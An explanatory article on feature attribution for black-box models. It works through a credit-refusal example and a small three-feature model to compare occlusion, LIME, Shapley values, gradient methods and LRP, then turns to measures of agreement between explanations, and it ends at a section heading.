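# Feature attribution for black-box models, and agreement between explanations as a way of judging them

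## Black-box models, feature selection and feature attribution

Feature attribution is a family of techniques for explaining the predictions of machine-learning models. A feature is one input variable of a model, such as a column in a table, a word in a text or a pixel in an image. A feature attribution gives each feature a score for how much it contributed to a prediction. People use these scores when they cannot read the model itself. Different techniques often give different scores for the same prediction, and researchers have compared the scores using statistics that other fields devised for comparing human judges.

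*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) constructs an example in which a model refuses an applicant credit. Four factors count against her: a short credit history, high utilization (she has used much of her available credit), a past delinquency and several recent credit inquiries. The model's score is the log-odds of default, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the probability that she defaults to the probability that she does not, so a higher score is worse for her. The delinquency adds 3 to the score and the inquiries add 2.5, each independently of the other factors. Short history and high utilization together add 4, but neither adds anything alone.

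One method, baseline Shapley, compares the applicant with a reference profile that the lender would approve. It switches the factors from the reference values to hers one after another, records how much each switch changes the score, and averages each factor's changes over every possible order. Short history changes the score by 4 if utilization has already switched and by 0 if it has not, so its average is 2, as is utilization's. Another method starts from the actual application and returns one factor at a time to its reference value.

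| Factor | Baseline Shapley | One factor changed at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High utilization | 2 | 4 |
| Delinquency | 3 | 3 |
| Inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Sum | 9.5 | 13.5 |

If the lender must give two reasons, they are delinquency and inquiries under Baseline Shapley, and credit history and utilization under the other method. The two lists don't overlap, even though both columns are calculated correctly for the same model.

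The applicant can conclude from the Shapley list that delinquency and inquiries account for the largest shares of the gap between her score and the reference, but not that her utilization did little harm. If the credit bureau had misreported her utilization, the list would give her no reason to check it. The one-at-a-time list is better for this purpose, though its scores add up to 13.5 when the gap is only 9.5, because it counts the joint effect twice. The one-at-a-time method can also miss an effect entirely, as with a penalty, mentioned by Shanklin and colleagues, that applies if either of two factors is adverse. For an applicant with both, changing one alone leaves the penalty in place, so the method attributes none of it to either factor.

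An auditor who sees that the two lists differ can tell that the effect of some factors depends on others, because a purely additive score would give identical lists for the same reference profile. Identifying the main reasons is harder, because it depends on whether a main reason is a factor with a large share of the score or one whose correction would help the applicant most, and calculation can't settle that.

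The question has legal weight in the United States, where a creditor that refuses an application must disclose the principal reasons. Under the official interpretation by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), these reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", but the creditor need not describe how or why a factor hurt the applicant. In 2022 the bureau issued guidance that this duty applies in full to complex algorithms. It withdrew the guidance in 2025, but as Shanklin and colleagues note, the duty remains, and a 2026 revision of the regulation did not change it. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) describes the setting as adversarial because a refused customer may want to challenge the decision as discriminatory, while the lender usually chooses the explanation method.

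### Black boxes and ways of explaining them

A black-box model is one whose inputs and outputs people can observe but whose computation they cannot follow directly. The model may be too large to follow, as with a neural network that passes its inputs through millions of parameters and many nonlinear steps. People may also lack access to the model's internals. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, give the example of people who use a model through a programming interface and never see its structure.

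One response is to avoid black boxes. An intrinsically interpretable model is simple enough to read directly, like a short decision tree or a points table for credit scoring. The alternative is a post hoc explanation, which is computed for a model after it has been trained. The distinction is not always clear. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) warns that claims of inherent interpretability need checking, and cites the example of attention, a mechanism by which a neural network weights the words of a text. Researchers had treated attention weights as a built-in explanation until later work cast doubt on whether they reflected the model's reasoning.

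An explanation can also be global, describing a model's behaviour over a whole set of cases, or local, concerning one prediction. *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study of what experts want from explanations under European data-protection law, used both for a declined credit applicant. The global chart showed each feature's average contribution to the outcome. The local chart started from the model's average score for "bad credit", 0.30, and showed how much each feature contributed to the difference between that average and the applicant's score of 0.68, so the contributions had to sum to 0.38. A feature can rank high in the global chart and contribute nothing in the local one.

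Most work on disagreement concerns local, post hoc attribution. The best-known methods are LIME, SHAP and a group that uses the model's gradients. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, distinguish attribution from interpretability and causal effects, which people often confuse with it. Interpretability is a property of a model. A causal effect is what would follow from an outside intervention on a feature, whereas most attribution methods compute associations relative to a chosen baseline, the input that stands for a feature being absent. In the loan case, the baseline was the approved profile, and a different profile would have produced different scores.

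### Choosing features before training

Feature selection comes earlier, when a modeller decides which features to train on. Guyon and Elisseeff (2003), in *An Introduction to Variable and Feature Selection*, illustrate the need for it with a study of gene activity, which may record 6,000 to 60,000 genes for fewer than 100 patients. A model with so many inputs and so few cases can easily fit noise.

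Filter methods score the features before any model is trained, for instance by each feature's correlation with the outcome, and keep those with the best scores. They are fast, but a filter that scores each feature separately misses features that are useful only in combination. Guyon and Elisseeff construct a data set with two inputs, each roughly 0 or 1, in which cases belong to one class when the inputs match and to the other when they differ. Neither input is any use alone, but the two together separate the classes easily.

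Wrapper methods train the intended model on various subsets of the features and compare how well each version predicts. Embedded methods select features during training. For example, a decision tree splits on only some features, and a linear model with a suitable penalty on its weights ends up with many weights at exactly zero.

A wrapper needs a way to search the subsets of features because trying them all soon becomes impractical. Each feature is either in or out, so n features give 2ⁿ subsets. *ALICE* (Anasashvili and Jeleskovic, 2024) gives the figure for 20 features as 1,048,576. At one minute of training per subset, that would take about two years. With 40 features, there are more than a trillion subsets.

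Backward elimination is the standard shortcut:

1. Train a model on all the features and measure its performance on data held back from training.
2. For each feature still in the set, train a new model without it and measure again.
3. Drop the feature whose removal improved performance most or, if every removal did damage, the one whose removal hurt least.
4. Go back to step 2 with the smaller set, continue until one feature is left, and keep the subset that performed best along the way.

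For 20 features, this means training one model on the full set, then 20 models, then 19, and so on down to 2, for a total of 210. If each model takes a minute to train, that is three and a half hours. But the procedure is greedy, so a feature dropped early never returns, even if it would have been valuable in the smaller set. Forward selection instead starts with no features and adds the most helpful one at each step. It would do badly on Guyon and Elisseeff's pair of inputs, because neither looks worth adding first. Backward elimination would keep both, because removing either ruins the predictions.

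Sources differ somewhat on how much such searches overfit by picking features that happen to suit the data at hand. *Feature Selection Tutorial with Python Examples* (2021) calls overfitting a recognised problem of wrappers. Guyon and Elisseeff think greedy searches are fairly robust against it and suggest that a coarse search may even help reduce it.

### A feature can be dispensable and still drive the model

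The order in which backward elimination drops features can differ completely from how much they matter to the model. Suppose a lender's table lists each applicant's income both per month and per year, and we rescale the two columns, z₁ and z₂, so that they are equal for every applicant. Three models that compute z₁, z₂ and (z₁ + z₂)/2 respectively then give identical predictions for everyone in the table.

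Backward elimination can drop z₁ without losing accuracy, because a model retrained without it gets the same information from z₂. But if the deployed model simply outputs z₁, changing z₁ alone changes the output by the same amount, and changing z₂ alone has no effect. Attribution by changing one feature at a time therefore attributes the output entirely to z₁, the feature that selection could drop. The results differ because selection measures how well a new model could do without the feature, while attribution measures the feature's effect in the model already trained.

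Even if a lender shows that its model would be just as accurate without utilization, the auditor therefore cannot conclude that utilization played no part in the refusal. This matters because the American rule concerns the factors actually scored. A large attribution score also does not mean that a feature is necessary for accuracy. Guyon and Elisseeff make the general point that a subset of features that is useful for prediction may leave out many features that are relevant but redundant.

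A feature that exactly copies another is redundant, but two noisy measurements of the same quantity can look redundant without being so. In one of Guyon and Elisseeff's examples, averaging two such features improves the separation between the classes by a factor of √2, so dropping one would reduce accuracy.

### Explanations as ratings

In a rating exercise, raters assign ratings to items. For example, if two clinicians examine the same patients and record whether each patient has a condition, the clinicians are the raters, the patients are the items, and the recorded diagnoses are the ratings. Some of their agreement will be due to chance, which coefficients such as Cohen's kappa correct for. Work on explanations uses the same scheme, but with four different things in the role of rater.

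| Rater | Items | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation method | Features behind one prediction | A score, a rank, or a place among the top-k features (the k largest scores, ignoring sign) |
| Trained model | Rows of data | The predicted class |
| Image | Explanation methods | The order in which a quality test ranks the methods on that image |
| Person | Words or image regions | Marked as a good reason for the prediction, or left unmarked |

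The most common comparison is between explanation methods. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), which gave the problem its name, reports that different methods often explain the same prediction differently and that practitioners have no principled way to choose between them. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) adds that practitioners have little concrete evidence about which explanation, if any, to trust. Anasashvili and Jeleskovic's ALICE framework instead treats models as the raters. It runs backward elimination on two models and compares their predictions at each stage. This measures agreement between predictions, and two models can make the same predictions from different features.

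Tomsett and colleagues studied saliency maps, which are attributions over the pixels of an image, and the metrics that researchers use to grade them. A metric applied to one image ranks the explanation methods by quality, so they treated each image as a rater. If the ranking changes from image to image, the metric is a poor guide to which method will do well on the next image. They admit that the analogy between images and raters is imperfect, but they used it to choose their statistics. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024) later used the same scheme.

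The clinicians are trying to answer the same question about each patient, whereas the two methods in the loan case computed different quantities. One computed shares of a total and the other computed the effect of single corrections, so their disagreement was not an error in either method.

### Consistent, correct and convincing

In psychological testing, a measurement is reliable if it gives consistent results and valid if it measures what it is meant to measure. A valid measurement must be reliable, but a reliable one can still be invalid. Tomsett and colleagues included an example among their saliency methods, an edge detector that they used as a baseline. It outlines the objects in a picture without using the neural network, and its maps look much like those of several real saliency methods. It returns the same map every time it is run on the same picture, but that map carries no information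 about the network.

Validity is harder to check because it requires a correct answer to compare with. Tomsett and colleagues tried to create correct answers by generating images from known rules, but this worked only for very simple models, whose results did not carry over to more complex ones. There may also be no single correct answer. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* repeats an earlier argument that a "true internal reason" for a model's decision generally does not exist. Even if that is right, some statements about a model are plainly false, such as "utilization had no effect on the score" in the loan case.

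Faithfulness is the property of explanations closest to validity. Jacovi and Goldberg define it as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and they contrast it with plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. Shanklin and colleagues refer to the model's behaviour instead of its reasoning. This standard is more workable for a black box, since an outsider can observe only its behaviour. Jacovi and Goldberg also want researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, because any explanation simplifies the model and will be wrong about it somewhere. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) still uses their definitions and their graded view.

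An explanation can be convincing without being faithful to how the model works, and the reverse is also possible. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the model when the highlights looked sensible, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model works. In their view, the worst case is one where a model predicts that a defendant will reoffend and a judge mistakes a convincing but unfaithful explanation for the model's actual reasons.

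Human raters can help assess an explanation's plausibility. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) notes that researchers often measure plausibility by how closely a model's highlights resemble those marked by people. According to *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024), research on large language models that explain their own answers has put too much emphasis on plausibility.

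An explanation can also be faithful to attribution scores without being faithful to the model. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) prints a refusal letter that a language model wrote from SHAP scores. The letter gives the applicant's estimated risk as 70% against a threshold of 25%, lists the length of the loan as the main reason, and advises her to ask for something closer to 18 months. The paper rates the letter fully faithful because it gets every SHAP value, sign and rank right. This doesn't establish that the scores are faithful to the credit model or that the advice is sound. The lender could check the advice by running the model again with an 18-month loan.

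## How the main attribution methods compute their scores

The two methods in the loan case gave different answers because two of the factors had an effect only in combination. A model with three features has the same property and is small enough to work through by hand:

f(x₁, x₂, x₃) = 3·x₁·x₂ + 2·x₃

The prediction to explain is the model's output of 5 at (1, 1, 1). The baseline is (0, 0, 0), where the output is 0. Several methods use only the model's outputs at the eight inputs where each feature is either on (its actual value, 1) or off (its baseline value, 0).

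| Features that are on | Output |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| x₁ only, or x₂ only | 0 |
| x₃ only | 2 |
| x₁ and x₂ | 3 |
| x₁ and x₃, or x₂ and x₃ | 2 |
| All three | 5 |

### Removing one feature at a time

Leave-one-out occlusion is the one-at-a-time method from the loan case. Its formula is:

scoreᵢ = f(x) − f(x with feature i at its baseline value)

Switching off x₁ lowers the output from 5 to 2, and so does switching off x₂. Switching off x₃ lowers it from 5 to 3. The scores are these drops in output, (3, 3, 2), so x₁ and x₂ tie for first. With n features, the method requires n + 1 runs of the model, and the user needs to see only the outputs.

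Changing a single pixel seldom affects a model's output, so users cover a patch of the image at a time. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) covered portions of an image to find which parts of the scene mattered for the classification. The user has to choose what replaces the patch, and the choice affects what the score means. Sarpong and Commey list zeros, a blur and values sampled from the data among the options.

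Permutation importance applies a similar idea to a whole data set, so it is a global method. It starts from a trained model and rows whose true outcomes are known:

1. Measure the model's error on the rows.
2. Shuffle one column, so that each row receives some other row's value for that feature.
3. Measure the error again. The increase is the feature's importance.
4. Restore the column and go on to the next one.

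Unlike backward elimination, this involves no retraining. It takes one pass over the data for each shuffle, and users often average several shuffles.

Suppose that the eight combinations of on/off inputs are equally common and that the true outcome always equals f. Shuffling x₁ changes its value in half the rows, and the change matters only where x₂ is on, so a quarter of the predictions are wrong by 3. Shuffling x₃ makes half the predictions wrong by 2. The importances are (2.25, 2.25, 2) if we use mean squared error and (0.75, 0.75, 1) if we use mean absolute error, so x₃ moves from last to first.

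### LIME: fitting a linear model nearby

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations). LIME approximates the black-box model near one input with a linear model and uses the linear model's coefficients as the feature scores.

1. Divide the input into parts that a person can recognise, such as words or patches of similar pixels.
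2. Make N variants of the input by switching off random parts, for instance by deleting words or greying out patches.
3. Run the black box on every variant.
4. Give each variant a weight that shrinks with its distance from the original.
5. Fit a linear model to the outputs, allowing at most K parts to have a nonzero coefficient.

In symbols, with zᵢ equal to 1 if part i is on and 0 if it is off, LIME looks for the linear model g(z) = c + Σ wᵢzᵢ that minimises

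Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))², where π(z) = exp(−D² / σ²)

D is the distance between the variant and the original, and σ sets the width of the neighbourhood. Ribeiro and colleagues select at most K parts with lasso, a form of regression that pushes weak coefficients to zero, and then refit the coefficients of those parts by least squares.

Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to expose a flaw in a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out data. For one message, LIME gave weight to the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The high accuracy was therefore a poor guide to how the classifier would do elsewhere. Ribeiro and colleagues also point out that LIME can't explain some predictions. If a model calls sepia-toned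 photographs "retro", for example, switching patches of the image on and off can't show why.

For the worked model, we can skip the sampling and fit the linear model to all eight on/off inputs with equal weights. The coefficient of x₁ is then the average output with x₁ on (2.5) minus the average with x₁ off (1), which is 1.5. The same calculation gives 1.5 for x₂ and 2 for x₃, so x₃ is now the most important feature.

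The coefficients of x₁ and x₂ depend on the width σ. If D is straight-line distance, D² is the number of features that are off, and both coefficients equal 3 / (1 + e^(−1/σ²)). The coefficient of x₃ is 2 for any width.

| Width σ | x₁ and x₂, each | x₃ | Sum of the three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited (equal weights) | 1.50 | 2 | 5.00 |
| 2 | 1.69 | 2 | 5.37 |
| 1.2 | 2.00 | 2 | 6.00 |
| 1 | 2.19 | 2 | 6.39 |
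| 0.5 | 2.95 | 2 | 7.89 |
| Approaching 0 | 3.00 | 2 | 8.00 |

The feature x₁ has its full effect of 3 when x₂ is on and no effect when x₂ is off. Nearly all the variants in a narrow neighbourhood have x₂ on, but many in a wide one have it off. The ranking changes at a width of about 1.2, and the model provides no basis for choosing a width above or below that.

LIME needs only the model's outputs, and it runs the model N times for each explanation. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues used 5,000 variants to explain one prediction of a 1,000-tree random forest in under 3 seconds on a laptop. Explaining one prediction by Inception, a large image network, took about 10 minutes.

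### Shapley values and KernelSHAP

Lloyd Shapley proposed his value in 1953 as a way to divide the proceeds of a joint venture among its participants. In attribution, the participants are features. A value function v(S) gives the model's output when only the features in the set S are known. For the worked model, we can read its values off the table of eight outputs.

As in the loan case, the method averages each feature's effect over every order of switching the features on. Three features have six orders. In three of them x₁ comes on before x₂ and adds nothing, and in the other three it comes on after x₂ and adds 3, so its average is 1.5. So is that of x₂. Because x₃ adds 2 in every order, the Shapley values are (1.5, 1.5, 2). Grouping the orders by the set S of features already on gives the usual formula:

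φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of features that excludes feature i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The factorials give the fraction of all feature orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, named the approach SHAP and connected it with LIME. They observed that LIME and several other methods all describe a prediction with a model of the form g(z) = φ₀ + Σ φᵢzᵢ, and they proved that only Shapley values give such a model three properties:

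- Local accuracy: g equals f at the input being explained.
- Missingness: a feature that is absent from the input scores 0.
- Consistency: if the model changes so that a feature's contribution rises or stays the same whatever the other features do, its score does not fall.

The theorem applies once someone has chosen the value function. SHAP uses the model's average output over the possible values of the unknown features, and its versions differ in whether those values depend on the known ones. The theorem also doesn't show that every user needs the three properties. For example, the loan applicant who wanted to know which correction would help her most didn't need scores that add up.

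KernelSHAP is Lundberg and Lee's way of obtaining Shapley values from LIME's regression. It drops the limit on the number of features and replaces LIME's distance weights. If k of the n features are on, the weight is

π = (n − 1) / [ C(n, k) · k · (n − k) ]

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k features from n. The weight is infinite when all the features are on or all are off, which forces the fitted model to match the black box exactly at the input and at the baseline. In the worked model the other six inputs each have weight 1/3, and the regression returns (1.5, 1.5, 2). With ten features, a variant with one or nine features on has weight 0.1, and a variant with five on has about 0.0014. LIME gives high weight only to variants close to the full input, whereas these weights are just as high close to the baseline.

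Exact calculation requires 2ⁿ values of v, which Sarpong and Commey consider generally infeasible beyond 20 features. The alternatives are to sample orders at random or to run KernelSHAP's regression on a sample of the variants. Lundberg and Lee found that the regression needed fewer runs of the model than sampling orders did for similar accuracy. Both methods use only the model's outputs. For models made of decision trees, the later TreeSHAP algorithm uses the tree structure to compute exact values in time proportional to the product of the number of trees, the number of leaves and the square of the depth.

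### Gradients

The gradient of a model with respect to a feature, ∂f/∂xᵢ, is the rate at which the output changes as the feature changes slightly. For the worked model, ∂f/∂x₁ = 3·x₂, which is 3 when x₂ is 1, and all three gradients are (3, 3, 2). For a neural network, one forward pass and one backward pass give the gradients for all the features, however many there are. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) used these gradients to make saliency maps for image classifiers.

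Gradient methods are fast, but they require access to the network's internals and a differentiable model. A decision tree's output is constant except where it jumps at a split, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere.

Gradients also depend on units. If we record x₃ in tenths, its value becomes 10, and its coefficient must become 0.2 to keep the model's predictions the same. The gradient then falls from 2 to 0.2. Gradient times input multiplies each gradient by the feature's value, so x₃ scores 2 in either unit. In the worked model every feature equals 1, so this method gives the same scores as the gradient, (3, 3, 2). But any feature with a value of 0, such as a black pixel, scores 0 however much the model relies on it.

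Both methods depend only on how the model behaves close to the input. Sarpong and Commey give the example f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x) at x = 1. Moving x from 0 to 1 raises the output by 0.993, but the curve has levelled off by x = 1 and its gradient there is only 0.034. A method that uses only this gradient scores the feature as nearly irrelevant.

SmoothGrad deals with a different weakness, which is that gradient maps of images tend to look noisy. Smilkov and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, add random noise to the image n times, compute the gradient for each noisy copy and average the results:

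SmoothGradᵢ = (1/n) Σ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x + εⱼ), with each εⱼ drawn from a normal distribution

*White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) gives 10–20% of the range of pixel values as the usual standard deviation of the noise. In the worked model, the noisy gradients for x₁ average 3, so SmoothGrad gives x₁ the same score as the plain gradient does. SmoothGrad requires n forward and backward passes.

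*Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes SmoothGrad as averaging the gradients, while Sarpong and Commey's formula averages their absolute values. If a feature's gradient is +1 in half the copies and −1 in the other half, its score is 0 with the signed average and 1 with the absolute values. Sarpong and Commey note that only the signed average is the exact gradient of a smoothed version of the model. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* credits SmoothGrad with maps closer to what people expect, which is a claim about plausibility.

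Integrated Gradients, from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, collects gradients all the way from the baseline x′ to the input x:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

As α goes from 0 to 1, the point moves along the straight line from the baseline to the input. In the worked model it passes through (α, α, α), where the gradient for x₁ is 3α. The average of 3α over the line is 1.5, so the scores are (1.5, 1.5, 2). On the curve that levels off, the method recovers the full 0.993. In practice, a program adds up the gradients at typically 20 to 300 steps, according to Sarpong and Commey, and each step requires a forward and a backward pass.

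Integrated Gradients and Shapley values agree in this example, but they can differ. If the joint term were 3·x₁·x₂², all eight on/off outputs would stay the same, because squaring 0 or 1 doesn't change it, so the Shapley values would stay the same too. Integrated Gradients also uses points between 0 and 1, so its scores would become (1, 2, 2).

The scores also depend on the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues look for a baseline at which the prediction is close to zero, and suggest a black image for vision models and an all-zero embedding for text (an embedding is the list of numbers that stands for a word inside the model). If the baseline for the worked model were (1, 0, 0), x₁ would not change along the line, so it would score 0 and the full result would be (0, 3, 2).

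The path also affects the scores. If we kept the original baseline but raised x₁ to 1 before changing x₂, the scores would again be (0, 3, 2). The argument for the straight line is symmetry, which means that two features with interchangeable roles and equal values should get equal scores. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) restates the result that other paths keep all the method's formal properties except possibly symmetry. Integrated Gradients was originally claimed to be the only method with its properties, but later work found counterexamples. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, then proved uniqueness from other sets of conditions.

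### Passing scores back through a network

Some methods for neural networks replace the ordinary gradient with other rules. DeepLIFT runs the network on both the input and the baseline and measures how much each neuron's activation differs between the two. It then passes the difference in output back through the layers, so that the contributions of the input features add up to that difference.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the output score and divides it among the neurons one layer down, in proportion to what each contributed. It repeats this until it reaches the input. If a neuron has a relevance of 6 and its two inputs contributed 2 and 1, they receive 4 and 2.

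Grad-CAM works on convolutional networks, which process images through layers of local filters. It takes the maps that the last such layer produces, weights each by its average gradient, adds them up, sets negative values to zero and enlarges the result to the size of the image. This gives a coarse heat map of the regions that favour a class.

Each of the three methods takes about one forward and one backward pass and needs access to the model's internals. They are also more closely related to the gradient methods than their descriptions suggest. Sarpong and Commey cite a proof that a common version of LRP equals gradient times input in networks that have no constant terms and use the ReLU activation, which sets negative values to zero.

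Researchers now use these methods on language models, where the features are tokens (words and word fragments). In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used AttnLRP, a version of LRP, to study why language models with up to 8 billion parameters choose a wrong token. They explain the wrong token's logit, or raw score, minus the logit of a correct alternative. To score a token in the prompt, their software computes a modified gradient times input for each number in the token's embedding and adds up the results. One backward pass scores every token in the prompt. Occlusion would need a separate run for each token, and prompts from one of their benchmarks averaged 12,374 tokens.

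In one case, a user asked for a travel itinerary without commas, but a model with 0.6 billion parameters wrote a comma. A positive score means a token pushed the model towards the comma, and a negative score means it pushed the model towards the alternative, "and". The word "commas" in the instruction had a clearly negative score in a 4-billion-parameter model but not in the small one, so the instruction had too little influence on the small model.

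Tan and colleagues also compared methods on 60 failures by masking the highest-scoring tokens until the model no longer preferred the wrong token. This took an average of 1.7 tokens with AttnLRP's ranking, 2.0 with another version of LRP, and 3.7 with the plain gradient. The gradient's ranking failed to change the preference in about 3% of cases. These results support using LRP to find tokens whose removal changes the model's preference, but the study covered only selected failures. Tan and colleagues kept 17–41% of the failures on each benchmark, mainly because they required that replacing a single token be enough to correct the failure.

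### Completeness

An attribution is complete if its scores sum to the prediction minus the baseline prediction, f(x) − f(x′). In the worked model that difference is 5.

| Method | Scores | Sum | Complete in general? | Access needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | (3, 3, 2) | 8 | No | Outputs | n + 1 runs |
| LIME, equal weights | (1.5, 1.5, 2) | 5 | No | Outputs | One run per variant |
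| LIME, very narrow | (3, 3, 2) | 8 | No | Outputs | One run per variant |
| Shapley values | (1.5, 1.5, 2) | 5 | Yes | Outputs | 2ⁿ runs if exact |
| KernelSHAP | (1.5, 1.5, 2) | 5 | Yes | Outputs | One run per variant |
| Gradient | (3, 3, 2) | 8 | No | Internals | One pass each way |
| Gradient times input | (3, 3, 2) | 8 | No, but yes for linear models | Internals | One pass each way |
| SmoothGrad | (3, 3, 2) | 8 | No | Internals | One pass each way per noisy copy |
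| Integrated Gradients | (1.5, 1.5, 2) | 5 | Yes | Internals | One pass each way per step |

DeepLIFT is complete by design. The standard rules of LRP also preserve a total, but that total is f(x) itself, so the scores are complete in this sense only when the baseline prediction is zero. AttnLRP relaxes the requirement to preserve the total. Grad-CAM does not require the values in its map to sum to any such total.

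LIME's scores with equal weights sum to 5 only by coincidence. For the model 12·x₁·x₂·x₃, the same fit would give each feature 3, for a sum of 9, while the Shapley values would be 4 each and sum to 12. Equal weights produce Banzhaf values, a concept from game theory, and these have no fixed total. Even in the worked model, the fit is poor at the input, where accuracy matters, because its constant term of −0.75 makes it predict 4.25 instead of 5. The very narrow version correctly predicts 5 at the input but predicts −3 at the baseline, where the true output is 0.

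Completeness lets a user treat the scores as shares and say that x₃ accounts for 2 of the 5 points, but it doesn't determine the shares. Scores of (0, 3, 2) and (5, 0, 0) are both complete, though no one would defend the second set for this model.

Practitioners seem to know that scores from different methods mean different things. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* reports that 24 of 25 data scientists interviewed did not consider the values directly comparable, because LIME gives the coefficients of a linear model and SHAP gives shares of a predicted probability. They compared the top features, their order and their signs instead, though in the worked model the order also differs between methods.

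### Differences of definition and sampling error

Every local method in the table gives x₃ a score of 2, because x₃ enters the model through a separate linear term. If the whole model were linear and the baseline zero, all of them except the gradient and SmoothGrad would give each feature its coefficient times its value. The methods disagree over x₁ and x₂ only because of their joint term, which occlusion credits in full to each feature and Shapley values split between them. Both calculations are exact, so more computing time won't make their scores agree.

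Sampling error is different because it shrinks with more samples. Suppose we estimate the Shapley values by drawing m orders at random. In each order, x₁ gets either 0 or 3 with equal probability, so its estimate has a standard error of 1.5/√m. With 10 orders, the estimate for x₁ or x₂ is above 2, and so wrongly ahead of x₃, in 34% of runs. With 100 orders, this happens in about one run in a thousand. As m grows, the estimate for x₁ converges to 1.5, so drawing more orders won't bring it to 3.

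Integrated Gradients has a similar numerical error, but it isn't random. If the program takes the gradient at the end of each step, a single step gives x₁ a score of 3, the same as gradient times input. With 20 steps the score is 1.575, and with 300 it is 1.505. Users can detect this error by checking completeness. At 20 steps the scores sum to 5.15 instead of 5, so more steps are needed. This check doesn't work for KernelSHAP, because its regression forces the sum to be right even when a small sample has made the individual scores wrong.

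Two LIME runs can give different scores because they use different random variants or different widths for the distance weights. Ribeiro and colleagues considered LIME fairly robust to sampling noise because of these weights. But the weights can increase the noise, since in a narrow neighbourhood most variants have almost no weight and a few determine the fit. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warned that fitting LIME explanations involves sources of uncertainty that users should not overlook. A user can check for sampling error by repeating the run with new random variants and then with more of them. If two analysts choose widths of 2 and 0.5 for the worked model, their scores for x₁ will settle at 1.69 and 2.95 over repeated runs, and they will still disagree about which feature matters most.

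## How agreement between explanations is measured

Several statistics measure how closely two explanations agree, and they can give very different results for the same pair. Suppose two methods score the same ten features, and we rank the features under each method by the absolute value of their scores.

| Feature | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
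| Rank by method 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| Rank by method 2 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 9 | 1 | 4 | 7 | 6 | 10 | 8 |

Suppose the top three features are A, B and C for method 1 and E, B and A for method 2. A has a positive score under both methods, while B has a positive score under method 1 and a negative one under method 2.

### Six measures based on interviews

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* based its six measures on what the 25 data scientists it interviewed regarded as disagreement. Of these, 21 looked at the set of top features, 19 at signs, 18 at the order of the top features, and 16 at the relative order of particular features, such as salary and credit score. The first four measures in the table concern the top k features. The other two apply to any set of features the user chooses, in the example all ten.

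| Measure | Definition | Example (k = 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Share of the top k that appears in both lists | 2/3 (A and B) |
| Rank agreement | Share that appears in both lists at the same rank | 1/3 (B) |
| Sign agreement | Share that appears in both lists with the same sign | 1/3 (A) |
| Signed rank agreement | Share that appears in both lists at the same rank with the same sign | 0 |
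| Rank correlation | Spearman's ρ between the two rankings | 0.62 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of feature pairs that both methods put in the same order | 33/45 = 0.73 |

Spearman's ρ is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. If there are no ties, its formula is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / [n(n² − 1)]

where dᵢ is the difference between the two ranks of feature i. In the example the squared differences sum to 62, and feature D alone, ranked fourth and ninth, accounts for 25 of that.

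Kendall's tau uses pairs of features instead. It subtracts the number of pairs in opposite orders from the number in the same order and divides by the total number of pairs:

τ = (33 − 12) / 45 = 0.47

Without ties, tau is twice the pairwise rank agreement, minus 1. So a pairwise rank agreement of 0.73 and a tau of 0.47 are the same result on two scales, though 0.73 looks much better.

These rankings use only the size of the scores, not their signs. The scores (3, −2, 1) and (−3, 2, −1) therefore have a rank correlation of 1, even though the two methods disagree about the direction of every feature. Pearson's correlation, which uses the raw scores, is −1. When most features hardly matter, rank correlation can instead be much lower than Pearson's. The scores (10, 0.03, 0.02, 0.01) and (10, 0.01, 0.02, 0.03) have a Pearson correlation of almost 1 but a rank correlation of only 0.2, because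 rank correlation gives the order of three negligible features as much weight as the order of important ones. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* gives examples of both kinds and uses the two correlations together for this reason.

### Results that depend on the measure

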